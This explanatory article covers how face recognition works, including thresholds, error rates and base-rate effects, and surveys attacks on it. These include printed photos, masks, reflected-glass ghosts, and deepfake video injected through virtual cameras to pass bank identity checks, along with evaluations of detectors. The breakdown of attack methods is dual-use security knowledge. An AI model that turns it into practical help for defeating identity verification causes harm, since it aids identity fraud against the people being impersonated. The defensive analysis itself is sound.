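# Attacks on face recognition, and how false matches spread through the identification process

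## How face recognition works and where it can go wrong

Face recognition systems automatically compare face images to judge whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock for their owner, border gates use it to compare a traveller with a passport photograph, and police forces use it to search large collections of photographs for a suspect. Every system stores a reference for each known person, either a face image or data computed from one, in a step called enrolment. The new image compared with these references is called the probe. The full set of references is called the gallery, or the watchlist when police search it live.

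Accuracy rose sharply after 2013, when developers adopted deep neural networks, programs that learn from many example images to tell faces apart. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) documents the gains in tests of companies' algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Face Recognition* (2026), Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They found him from a photograph in shadow and from another with his head turned 90 degrees, although a few pictures still failed. He writes that a successful search needs a recent leading algorithm, a reference of the right person that is not too old, and an unmanipulated probe of reasonable quality. Most attacks and accidents break one of these conditions.

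### From a camera frame to 512 numbers

When a traveller steps up to a border gate, a camera captures a frame and a detector marks the rectangle that holds the face. Software locates a few landmarks, commonly the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points fall in the same places for everyone. The recognition network computes a fixed-length list of numbers from the aligned crop. This list is called an embedding, or a template once the system has stored it.

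*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives typical data sizes for a surveillance camera: about 2 million pixel values in the scene, 12,544 pixels in the aligned crop (a square of 112 by 112) and 512 numbers in the embedding. Developers train the network to produce embeddings that are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people, without specifying which features it should use. No single number represents the width of a nose or the colour of the eyes, so when the network gets a face wrong, nobody can tell why by looking at the embedding.

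The network's accuracy depends on alignment. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, cite a result for FaceNet, an influential early network. Adding alignment raised its accuracy on a standard test from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of the errors.

In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe how the system detects a face, aligns it and computes an embedding both at enrolment and in later use. At enrolment, the system saves the result as a reference. In later use, it compares the new result, called the probe, with the saved reference. A bad probe spoils only one comparison, but a bad reference spoils every comparison with that record until someone replaces it.

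### Comparison and the threshold

Many current systems compare two embeddings by cosine similarity. If one draws each embedding as an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here x is the probe's embedding and y is the enrolled one. The formula multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means the embeddings are more similar.

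To show the arithmetic with three numbers instead of 512, suppose the enrolled embedding is (2, 1, 2) and the traveller's probe is (1, 2, 2). The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each arrow has length 3, so S = 8/9, or about 0.89. A stranger whose embedding is (−1, 2, 2) scores (−2 + 2 + 4)/9, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.60, the system matches the traveller but not the stranger. With a threshold of 0.40, it would match both, and the gate would admit the stranger too.

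The system's owner, not the network, sets the match threshold as a matter of policy, and a sensible value for one system can be useless for another. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance design, uses an ArcFace network and declares a match when cosine similarity is above 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people in crowds, uses the same type of network and the same measure with a threshold of 0.72, which its developers chose using only 200 test pairs. Even within one system, a threshold is reliable only for the kind of input it was tuned on. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) took thresholds that wrongly accept about 1% of different-person pairs on aligned crops and applied them to whole, unaligned images, where they wrongly accepted between 2.32% and 5.36%.

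A similarity score is not the probability that two images show the same person, even when it lies between 0 and 1. Grother ran one pair of photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2025 algorithm gave 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of different people score that high on it. A 2014 algorithm gave 0.562, which was a failed match because about 1 in 500 pairs of different people score that high on it. Reading these scores as "41% sure" and "56% sure" would make the weaker match look stronger. A third algorithm, whose scores are not limited to the range 0 to 1, gave 6803.72.

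Converting the score into "1 in 2 million" helps. That figure is how often two different people would look this alike, not the probability that these two images show the same person. That probability also depends on how likely a match was before anyone ran the comparison.

### One claimed identity, or a whole gallery

A border gate performs verification (1:1). The traveler claims an identity by presenting a passport, and the system compares their live face with the one reference for that identity. In identification (1:N), no identity is claimed, so the system compares the probe with every reference in the gallery and returns the most similar.

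Police use identification in two main ways. In a live search, software compares every face that passes a street camera with a watchlist. If a score passes the threshold, the software raises an alert within moments, and officers on the spot decide whether to stop the person. In a search of old footage, an investigator compares a still from a recording with a gallery that may hold millions of people. There is more time for checking, but the still may be poor and, unlike at a border gate, nobody can ask the suspect to face the camera again.

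Searches of old footage often use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, however low their scores, and a person reviews them. Grother also describes a variant from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, in which the threshold can be lowered in the middle of a case. In the example, a first search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and an optional second search at 42 returns two leads.

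### Four error rates

Verification has two ways to fail. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second. Imagine a test with 100,000 pairs of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person (the figures are invented):

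| Threshold | Different people who match | FMR | Same person, no match | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.1% | 12 | 1.2% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.01% | 40 | 4% |

The right row depends on which error matters more. A phone maker worried about thieves will choose a row further down the table, and a shop worried about annoying customers will choose one further up. Because the choice changes both error rates, either rate means little without the other. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives both for an algorithm a little better than the middle of NIST's field of more than 350. At an FMR of one in a million, its FNMR on border photographs was 0.0108, so it would turn away about 11 genuine travellers in 1,000.

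An FMR is also an average over the people in the test. Grother shows that a 2023 algorithm, at one fixed threshold, had an FMR of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

Identification needs its own pair of error rates, because one search involves many comparisons. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return someone anyway. It tends to rise as the gallery grows. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. When a system returns a fixed number of candidates without applying a threshold, the FPIR is 100%, because every search for someone who is not in the gallery returns a full list of other people.

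Grother and colleagues measured how many more people a search misses when the threshold is raised to limit false matches. With good portraits and a gallery of 12 million, the best algorithms of 2021 failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. When the threshold was set so that only 1 in 1,000 searches for unenrolled people returned anyone, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people, and the other leading ones missed more than 8%. The right face was often still ranked first, but its score was below the threshold. Algorithms have improved since, but in 2026 Grother still finds apparent strangers with high scores among the true matches. Some of these cases are twins or siblings, and others are clerical errors in which the same person was enrolled under a second name.

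### When true cases are rare

An operator who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right, but none of the four rates gives that probability alone. Grother uses the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with an FPIR of 1 in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the system wrongly flags about five of them. If two listed cheats also come in and the system catches both, five of its seven alerts are wrong, even though it correctly ignored 99.95% of the innocent visitors.

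If p is the share of visitors who really are on the list, the share of alerts that are wrong is

$$\frac{\text{FPIR}\,(1-p)}{\text{FPIR}\,(1-p) + (1-\text{FNIR})\,p}$$

If p is 2 in 10,000 and the software misses no one, 71% of matches are false. If p is 200 in 10,000, about 2% are false, with the same software, threshold and list. Statisticians call p the base rate. When it is very low, most positive results are wrong, even if the test is accurate.

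The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each of the force's live deployments, all at a threshold of 0.64. At Wood Green on 18 March 2026, an estimated 31,360 faces passed the cameras and the system raised 22 alerts, two of which the force records as confirmed false. The force divides those two errors by the number of faces and publishes a false alert rate of 0.006%, but they make up 9% of the alerts.

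The Met put its false alert rate over a full year at 0.0003% of more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The regional news site South East Londoner gives a rate of 0.56% for 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020, which makes sense only as a share of alerts. So nearly all of the Met's recent alerts were right, and most of those in 2020 were wrong. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. Its false alert rate per face was therefore about the same as the Met's, even though its only alert was wrong. One alert is a tiny sample, and deployment counts can't show whether hardly anyone on the watchlist walked by or the system missed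 people who did. The Met's record also doesn't count wanted people who passed without an alert, so it can't be used to calculate an FNIR.

### Where attacks and accidents enter

An attacker might try to pass as someone else, such as the owner of a stolen phone, by raising the similarity score with that person's reference. Attackers might also try to avoid being recognised, by lowering the score with their own reference. A person on a watchlist might do this, as might someone who applies for a second passport under a new name and hopes that the search for duplicates finds nothing. Researchers often call this second aim evasion, but Kilany and Mahfouz also use "evasion" in a wider sense common in computer security, for any attack that alters the input to a trained model, as opposed to "poisoning" its training data.

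Attacks also differ in where they enter the recognition process, which matters because a defence at one point may do nothing at another. Accidental errors enter at the same points.

| Entry point | To pass as someone else | To avoid being recognised | By accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the camera | A photo, screen or mask of an enrolled person | A disguise or covering | Bad light, blur, a turned head |
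| Behind the camera | False video fed to the software | An altered image file | Heavy compression, an unaligned image |
| In the network | A pattern computed to raise the score, or a planted backdoor | A pattern computed to lower the score | Misleading scores for unusual inputs or for some groups of people |
| At enrolment | A morph, one image blended from two people so that it matches both | A manipulated photo enrolled under a new name | An old photo, a wrong name, one person under two names |

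Some rows overlap. An attacker can print a computed pattern on a pair of glasses, so that it reaches the network through the camera, or add it to an image file. Attackers usually plant a backdoor while developers train the network, but Chen and colleagues show that they can also plant one at enrolment, without touching the network.

Face recognition can go wrong by accident in ordinary circumstances. Chen and colleagues asked 73 people who had used face recognition whether it had made mistakes with them, and 35 said that a system had taken them for someone else, while 59 said that one had failed to recognise them. These are recollections and don't give an error rate per use, but nobody was attacking those systems. NIST had to clean its own test sets of faces that appeared in tattoos, on T-shirts and in photographs on the wall behind the intended person.

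Grother shows that false matches and false non-matches can also both rise by accident, as when a head turns away from the camera. Moving the threshold cannot fix both, because it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. He gives an example of a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that scores high against a different person's picture. A blurred or tiny face sometimes matches the wrong person rather than nobody, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the cause was a distant camera or a deliberate attack.

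## Photos, masks and projected faces shown to the camera

An attacker can interfere with a face recognition system without touching its software, by showing the camera an object, such as a printed photo or a tablet playing a video, or by altering their own appearance. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 calls this a presentation attack. Face-matching software has little defence of its own against it, so developers add presentation attack detection (PAD), either as software that inspects the image or as extra sensors beside the camera. Companies that sell PAD often call it a liveness check.

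### Why a matcher accepts a photograph

A matcher has to recognise someone in a dim corridor from a studio portrait. Its training photographs of each person therefore come from different cameras and lighting, which makes the network insensitive to differences in colour, sharpness, shine and shadow. Those differences are also much of what distinguishes a face from a picture of one. A photo of a print has duller colours than the original and a faint grain from the paper, but after this training neither moves the embedding far. A good silicone mask replaces skin with rubber but keeps the shape and spacing of the target's features.

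The comparison does not check that the probe came from a living person. NIST had to remove faces on T-shirts and in wall photographs from its test sets, which were a harmless version of the same problem.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, measured the effect while preparing a different experiment. They displayed face photographs on a laptop, photographed the screen with a phone, and compared the results with the original files. With thresholds set for an FMR of 1%, three of their five matchers matched every recaptured face. A fourth failed on 3.7% and the fifth on 14.8%. Displaying the faces on a screen therefore did little to prevent a match, although an FMR of 1% is lax and the sample was probably small, since those two rates correspond to 1 and 4 out of 27.

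### Impersonation and concealment

Someone impersonating a phone's owner must present something that the detector classifies as a real face and the matcher scores as similar enough to the owner's reference. Someone hiding from a watchlist only has to avoid a match, which almost any large change to the face can do. Applying for a second passport under a new name is harder than hiding from a watchlist, because the disguised face must also pass as genuine when the passport office enrols it.

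*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) treats every impersonation as concealment too, since a person who looks like someone else no longer looks like themselves. But a person can conceal their identity without impersonating anyone, for example by wearing a scarf over their mouth.

Concealment is also hard to define as an attack. Ngan and colleagues included surgical and fabric face masks among their concealment attacks, though most people who wear them aren't trying to fool a camera. A detector can find a mask but can't determine why someone is wearing it.

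### What detectors measure

Many software detectors measure texture and reflection. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach back to formulas that compare each pixel with its neighbours to detect the different patterns of skin and print. Other early methods measured highlights, blur, distorted colours and camera noise. Newer detectors are neural networks that learn such cues from labelled examples of real faces and attacks. A sharper print or a better screen weakens the cues, and a material missing from the examples may produce cues that the network never learned.

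Depth sensors measure the distance to each part of the face, for instance by timing how long light takes to return. A photo or a tablet fails this check because it is flat. Some software estimates depth from an ordinary picture instead, which is cheaper but easier to fool. Worn masks defeat depth checks because they have a nose and cheeks in the right places.

Infrared cameras measure how a surface reflects light just beyond the visible range. Skin reflects this light differently from many papers and plastics. A face replayed on an ordinary screen almost disappears because the screen emits so little infrared. A mask that reflects infrared much as skin does can still pass.

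Detectors can also look for movement, such as blinking. A printed photo doesn't blink, but a person in a replayed video does, and an attacker can blink through eyeholes cut in a photo. CASIA-FASD, a public dataset of recorded attacks, includes photos cut this way. Some detectors look for a pulse instead, because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of facial skin. A mask hides that signal, but if a covering leaves enough skin bare, the attacker's own pulse is still visible.

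A challenge-and-response system asks for something an attacker could not have recorded in advance. It might tell the user to turn their head, or flash coloured light from the phone's screen and check that the face reflects it. This stops a photo or an old video, but it is weaker against a masked attacker, who can turn their head when asked. A computer-generated face that copies the attacker's movements live can also respond, and attackers may send video of such a face to the system in place of the camera's.

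Most of the public error rates in the rest of this section are for passive software, which uses an ordinary colour image or video and requires no action from the user. These rates don't apply to phones with depth sensors or to checks that use challenges.

### APCER, BPCER and IAPAR

A detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm on a real face. Part 3 of the standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, gives each error a rate. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. In NIST's test, each detector gave every image a score from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack). For a threshold T,

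$$\text{APCER}(T) = \frac{\text{attack images scoring below } T}{\text{all attack images}}$$

$$\text{BPCER}(T) = \frac{\text{genuine images scoring } T \text{ or higher}}{\text{all genuine images}}$$

Lowering T catches more attacks but also flags more real people, just as raising a match threshold keeps out more strangers and more genuine users. Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack. In a test with 950 easy prints and 50 difficult masks, a detector could miss every mask and still have an overall miss rate of 5%.

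Neither rate shows how often an impostor gets in, because the matcher still has to accept the face. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) measures how often an attack gets past both the detector and the matcher. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts with masks, the detector misses 10 of them, and the matcher accepts 6 of those 10 as the target. The APCER is 5% and the IAPAR is 3%. If the masks had been poor likenesses, the IAPAR could have been zero with the same detector. A low IAPAR can come from good detection or from bad masks, and testers should report which.

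### NIST's test of 82 detectors

In early 2023 NIST invited developers to submit passive detectors, and 45 of them submitted 82. Ngan and colleagues ran the detectors on about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attack images covering nine types of attack. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for concealment. The product ranking is now out of date, but the test is still useful because it showed how widely detectors differed.

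NIST reported each detector at two settings. For the convenience setting, it fixed the BPCER at 1% and reported the share of attacks missed. This setting suits a border gate, where nearly everyone is honest and each false alarm takes up an officer's time, though a gate with 10,000 travellers a day would still flag about 100 honest people. For the security setting, NIST fixed the APCER at 1% and reported the share of genuine images flagged, which suits access to a bank account.

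NIST described only the attacks that several developers detected well. It kept the others secret so that developers could not tune their software to them. The table gives the result of the best single detector in each column, which is not always the same one, and the result of combining four detectors.

| Impersonation attack | Attack images | Best detector: attacks missed at 1% BPCER | Best detector: genuine images flagged at 1% APCER | Four combined: attacks missed at 1% BPCER | Four combined: genuine images flagged at 1% APCER |
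|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20.0% | 10% | 15.9% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The best detectors had almost solved photos, screens and silicone masks, but not type 4 attacks. To limit misses to 1% of type 4 attacks, the best detector had to flag one genuine image in five, or 2,000 of the gate's 10,000 travellers. NIST didn't disclose what type 4 was, so outsiders can't judge how much skill or time it takes to prepare.

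Detectors also varied widely, so a buyer could not safely assume that a given product was close to the best. On photos and screens with their edges visible, the easiest impersonation attack in the test, four detectors missed nothing at the convenience setting, while a mid-ranked detector missed about 40%. Fifteen had a recorded APCER of 100%, but some of them were better than that figure suggests. Four of the 15 flagged no more than 2% of genuine images at the security setting, so they could separate most attacks from real faces. They had probably just failed to get their false alarms down to the required 1%. When a detector could not process an image, NIST counted that image as a suspected attack, so detectors that often failed on genuine photographs could not meet the 1% limit.

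In the ordinary images, the edge of the paper or tablet was usually visible, along with the hands holding it. When NIST cropped the images to remove both, the four detectors that had missed nothing missed between 0.5% and 22% of the attacks, and another went from missing 1.6% to 60%. That last detector seems to have relied heavily on the edges and hands, and much less on the difference between skin and a picture of skin. An attacker could remove the same clues by holding the picture closer to the camera.

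Concealment was harder to detect than impersonation, even in identical images. The best concealment detector missed 6% of the zoomed-in photos and screens, while the best impersonation detector missed 0.5%. For type 4 attacks, the miss rates were 62% and 13%. Fewer developers entered the concealment test, which may explain part of the gap. Detectors that did both jobs also gave different results on the same attacks, so their developers had probably designed the two functions for different threats.

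To combine detectors, NIST simply added the scores that four of them gave to the same image:

$$s_{\text{combined}} = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4$$

Adding the detectors' scores helps when they make different mistakes. If one gives a mask a slightly negative score and the other three give it high positive scores, the total still marks it as an attack. For type 1 impersonation, the share of missed attacks fell from 7% to 0.4%. Addition doesn't always help. In the concealment test, a different set of four missed 15% of zoomed-in photos and screens, while the best single detector missed 6%. NIST chose detectors that had done well on at least one attack type in the same evaluation, so the gain might be smaller on attacks it hadn't used to choose them. By NIST's timings, running the four impersonation detectors one after another would take about 11 seconds per image on its test machine.

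Some detectors missed fewer attacks on video than on still images. NIST tested 79 impersonation videos and a still from each. One detector's miss rate at the convenience setting fell from 12% on stills to 6% on video, while another's rose from 1% to 4%. With so few recordings, each difference is only a few attacks.

NIST also compared false alarms by race and sex, after setting each detector's threshold to flag about 3% of white men. No group had consistently more false alarms, but the rates for other groups varied from one detector to the next, so a buyer would have to check the rates for the particular detector.

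### Attacks and cameras absent from training

The developers in NIST's test could have prepared for every type of attack, because all the types were publicly known. Detectors in use also have to handle new cameras, lighting and materials. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether foundation models would handle them better. Developers train these large networks on very broad data and then adapt them to particular tasks. Training on a large share of the internet's pictures might give a network more information about paper, screens and skin than training on only a few thousand recorded attacks.

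The tests used four public datasets, made up mostly of prints and screen replays. Each model's score was the average of its APCER and BPCER, so random guessing gives 50%. In the first test, 16 models that accept both pictures and text, with no special training, judged whether each face was real. The best had an average error of 31.1%, and several were close to 50%. One model had an error of 9.2% on one dataset and 47.3% on another, so a good result on one dataset did not predict a good result on the next.

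Training on real and fake faces helped a great deal, but mainly on images from the dataset used for training. The researchers took 30 image networks, trained a simple classifier on top of each with one dataset at a time, and tested it on all four. The network that did best on the datasets used to train its classifiers had an error of 1.6% on those and 32.0% on the others. Adjusting the networks themselves lowered both errors. The best network overall then had an error of 0.4% on new images from its training dataset and 19.8% on the other three datasets.

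That same network's average error over all four datasets was 3.5% when it was trained on Replay-Attack and 21.4% when it was trained on OULU-NPU, even though OULU-NPU has the widest variety of cameras. Most of the attacks in all four datasets were prints and replays, so the models were failing on familiar kinds of attack recorded with a different camera or screen, or in a different room. A vendor's accuracy on its own test images is therefore weak evidence of how well its detector will work in a customer's building.

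Manasa and colleagues tested masks made of a new material, stretchy nylon. They bought 28 masks from an online seller, each printed with a person's face, and recorded them with a smartphone. They put the masks on both people and mannequins, either over the face or on the back of the head. This produced 51,218 attack images to compare with 3,760 genuine images of 100 people.

Five existing detectors, none of them trained on nylon, then classified the images. The researchers used four versions of each detector, each trained on a different combination of three out of four public datasets, and averaged the results. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the APCER and BPCER are equal.

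| Detector | Worn over a face | Worn on the back of a head | Front of a mannequin | Back of a mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 28.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

Two of the five detectors did quite well against a material they hadn't been trained on, so a new type of mask doesn't necessarily defeat every detector. Nylon blurs and stretches the printed face, and the detectors may have learned similar cues from prints. GACD's 17.4% is an average over four versions with a standard deviation of 20.8 percentage points, so at least one version failed badly while others did far better. CF, the best detector on masks worn over a face, was unstable on mannequins. When set to miss 5% of the front-facing masks, it flagged an average of 29.5% of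 genuine images, but only 4.8% when set to miss 10%.

All the genuine participants in the experiment were Asian, so the false alarm rates may not hold for other people. The researchers filmed the masks on the backs of heads with the phone's rear camera and the genuine faces with its front camera, and this difference may have affected the error rates. They also didn't test a matcher, so the results don't show how many of the masks would have passed as the people printed on them, and there is no IAPAR to compare with the detection errors.

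### A reflected face over the real one

Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested an attack based on Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage trick in which an angled pane of glass reflects a hidden actor so that a transparent figure seems to stand on the stage. In their version, the glass is between the camera and the attacker and reflects a picture of the target's face from a screen, so the camera records both faces in the same place. The attacker does not need access to the matcher or knowledge of how it works, unlike an attacker who computes a pattern to wear on the face.

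The brightness of the recorded image is a weighted sum:

$$I_{\text{captured}} = (1-R)\, I_{\text{real}} + R\, I_{\text{ghost}}$$

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, which the researchers put at about 9%. The picture of the target therefore has to be about ten times as bright as the real face for the two to contribute equally. The researchers tested brightness ratios only up to ten, so the real face was stronger in most of the recordings.

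The test used 8,482 frames from videos made for 100 identities. The "real" faces were photographs on a laptop screen, not living people. The next table gives the share of frames that each of five matchers accepted as someone other than the person on the laptop. The columns for the target and for a third person add up to the total, apart from small discrepancies in the published figures.

| Matcher | Accepted at FMR 5% | As the target | As a third person | Videos with at least one accepted frame | Accepted at FMR 1% | As the target |
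|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 9% | 0.04% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 0% | 27% | 5.52% | 5.52% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 0% | 27% | 7.26% | 7.26% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 20.35% | 93% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 25.34% | 99% | 13.67% | 0% |

Most of the 32.75% IAPAR for ArcFace, the highest that Fitzsimmons and Czajka report, is not successful impersonation. In about three quarters of those frames, ArcFace matched a third person whose picture was on neither screen. At the stricter threshold, it never matched the target. At an FMR as high as 5%, some matches with third people would happen without any attack. The researchers also set their thresholds with images from three other datasets, so the thresholds may not suit these recordings.

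The strongest evidence of impersonation comes from AdaFace and buffalo_l, which accepted 5.5% and 7.3% of frames as the target at an FMR of 1%. At that threshold, at least one frame passed in 22% and 27% of the videos, which would be enough to get past a system that keeps checking frames until one passes. However, an FMR of 1% is 10,000 times looser than the one-in-a-million setting at which NIST has compared border algorithms. MagFace resisted best, but it also failed to recognise 14.8% of recaptured faces with no ghost over them.

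The ghost was better at hiding the first person than at producing a match to the second. At an FMR of 5%, the matchers recognised the person on the laptop in only 37% to 62% of frames, which may be low enough for someone who wants to avoid a watchlist.

The tests of attack detectors are much harder to interpret, because the baseline was itself an attack. The paper labels it a clean live face, but it was a face on a laptop screen, which the detectors should have rejected as a replay attack. Without the ghost, the three detectors passed 94.3%, 95.0% and 89.8% of frames as live. With the ghost at 70% to 100% of its full strength, they passed 96.3%, 87.6% and 79.8%. The detectors were therefore already failing without the ghost, and adding it made two of them slightly more likely to detect the attack.

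Fitzsimmons and Czajka also ran four detectors built to find morphs, blended images that match two people. At a threshold meant to flag 3% of genuine images, the detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the ghost frames. The one that missed 61% also missed all of the ordinary digital morphs the researchers made for comparison, so we can learn little about ghosts from its failure. The ghost frames also did not behave like successful morphs, since no matcher accepted more than 0.4% of them as both people.

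The researchers chose screens to make the experiment easy to repeat, and they argue that living subjects would not change their main conclusions. This is doubtful for the attack detectors, because a living face has depth, moves on its own and reflects the light of the room, and any of these might help a detector or make the reflection less convincing. The researchers did not test their suggestion that an attacker could change the reflected picture in real time to answer a challenge, and they used no depth-sensing hardware.

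The paper says the attack defeats matching, presentation attack detection and morph detection at the same time. But it reports those results separately and never gives the share of frames that both passed the detectors and matched the target. The figures it labels IAPAR are almost exactly the sum of matches with the target and matches with third people, so they appear to come from the matcher alone. The experiment shows that a reflected face can sometimes fool a matcher at a loose threshold, but without a joint count it doesn't show how often an attacker would get through a complete system.

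## Fake video fed in place of the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the real camera and feeds the recognition software a false picture or video as if it were the camera's output. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, defines the attack as replacing the captured image before the software extracts features from it. Presentation attacks, such as those using a mask or a reflected face, happen in front of the camera, which also records rubber, glass or the edge of a screen. Because injection bypasses the camera, the ISO/IEC 30107 standard for presentation attacks doesn't cover it.

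Kévin Carta, who runs a testing laboratory and edits the new standard, explains in *Injection attack* (2025) why injection appeals to attackers. When a deepfake is played on a tablet, good detectors easily notice the tablet. The same file, when injected, loses little or no quality and has no glare, paper grain or visible screen edge. A detector that looks for those signs may find none, leaving only flaws in the fake face itself to detect.

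Readers therefore can't tell from the word "deepfake" in a news report which kind of attack took place. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that a gang in the Indian state of Gujarat is accused of using AI tools to make victims' photographs blink, then showing the videos on screens during identity checks. That would be a presentation attack, even though the video was synthetic.

### Why a user's own device is exposed

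A border agency owns the camera in its gate and can post a guard beside it. But a bank that opens accounts online receives video from an applicant's laptop or phone, and it can't directly observe the room or the camera. The applicant can install software on the device, modify it, or replace it with a program that imitates a phone.

ISO/IEC's draft divides the methods into two types. In one, the attacker substitutes a false camera, such as a "virtual camera", a program that appears in the computer's list of cameras but plays whatever its user chooses. In the other, the attacker replaces the data from a real camera on its way to the recognition software. Computers are easier to attack because virtual cameras are ordinary software there. On a phone, the attacker usually needs more skill and a modified operating system.

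In Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn that border systems could be exposed to injection even when they use the operator's own cameras, because they increasingly send images over digital channels. The experts also expect injection to scale better than masks and prints, because an attacker who finds a working route can reuse it many times.

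### How a fake face answers a request to turn

The simplest video to inject is a stolen recording of the target. Attackers can also use deepfake software to make a fake video, and two techniques matter most for identity checks. Face swapping takes video of the attacker and replaces the face with the target's, usually leaving the attacker's head, hair and background unchanged. Face reenactment takes a picture of the target and animates it to follow the movements in another video.

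Both can run live. If a bank's app asks the user to turn left, the attacker turns left, and the software draws the target's face at the new angle in each frame. A check that only measures whether the head turned will pass the video. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, reports that an earlier assessment called LiveBugger found this weakness in leading commercial services, which often checked whether the action was correct rather than where the video came from.

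Live fakes are harder to make convincing than prepared ones. An attacker who prepares a video in advance can spend days removing its flaws, whereas live software has a fraction of a second per frame. Extreme angles are difficult for the software. A hand passing in front of the face is also difficult, because the software has to distinguish the hand's pixels from the face's.

### Attesting the device and signing the data

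One defence is to reject video from untrustworthy devices. An app can check for virtual cameras, phone emulators and modified operating systems, but an attacker who controls the device may be able to falsify the results. Attestation is a stronger defence, in which a protected chip uses its secret key to sign a statement about the device's software, and the server checks the signature.

Attestation of a phone's operating system doesn't necessarily cover its camera, and a separate webcam may have no protected chip. The experts in Biometric Update's report consider attestation by the camera's built-in software technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many consumer cameras remain unprotected. Until cameras with this feature are common, a service that requires them will turn away honest customers with older equipment.

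Signing the captured data protects it on the way to the server, because the signature no longer matches if anyone changes a frame after the device has signed it. But an app that signs whatever arrives from the operating system will put a valid signature on a virtual camera's video. ISO/IEC's draft requires cryptographic protection for the whole channel from the camera onwards, though it acknowledges that an application on a computer or phone cannot reliably verify that its data came from the trusted camera. A perfect signature from the camera itself would prevent this substitution, but an attacker could still hold up a screen or wear a mask.

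### Unpredictable challenges

A prepared video is much less useful if the attacker can't predict what the app will ask for. If the app asks only for "left then right" or "right then left", two recordings cover every case. Five different actions in random order give 120 possible sequences, more than the roughly 100 that ISO/IEC's draft gives as an example of a large enough number. The server has to choose the order and encrypt it, or the attacker could read or change it on the device.

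ETV Bharat's *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (2026) reports an Indian government warning that fraudsters lure people into video calls, secretly record them blinking, speaking and turning their heads, and use the recordings to build deepfakes.

The server can also challenge the device by telling the camera to change focus and checking that the picture blurs at the right moment, or change the light by flashing colours on the phone's screen, as some checks against printed photos do. A live face swap is harder to catch this way than an old recording, because the attacker's real camera records the blur and the coloured light, and the software may carry some of these effects over to the new face.

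A challenge helps against live fakes mostly by provoking mistakes, which forensic software has to find. The software looks for blending edges, flicker, unnatural texture or a missing pulse. It tends to learn the flaws of the generators in its training data and to do worse on fakes from new generators.

### Measurements with live face swaps

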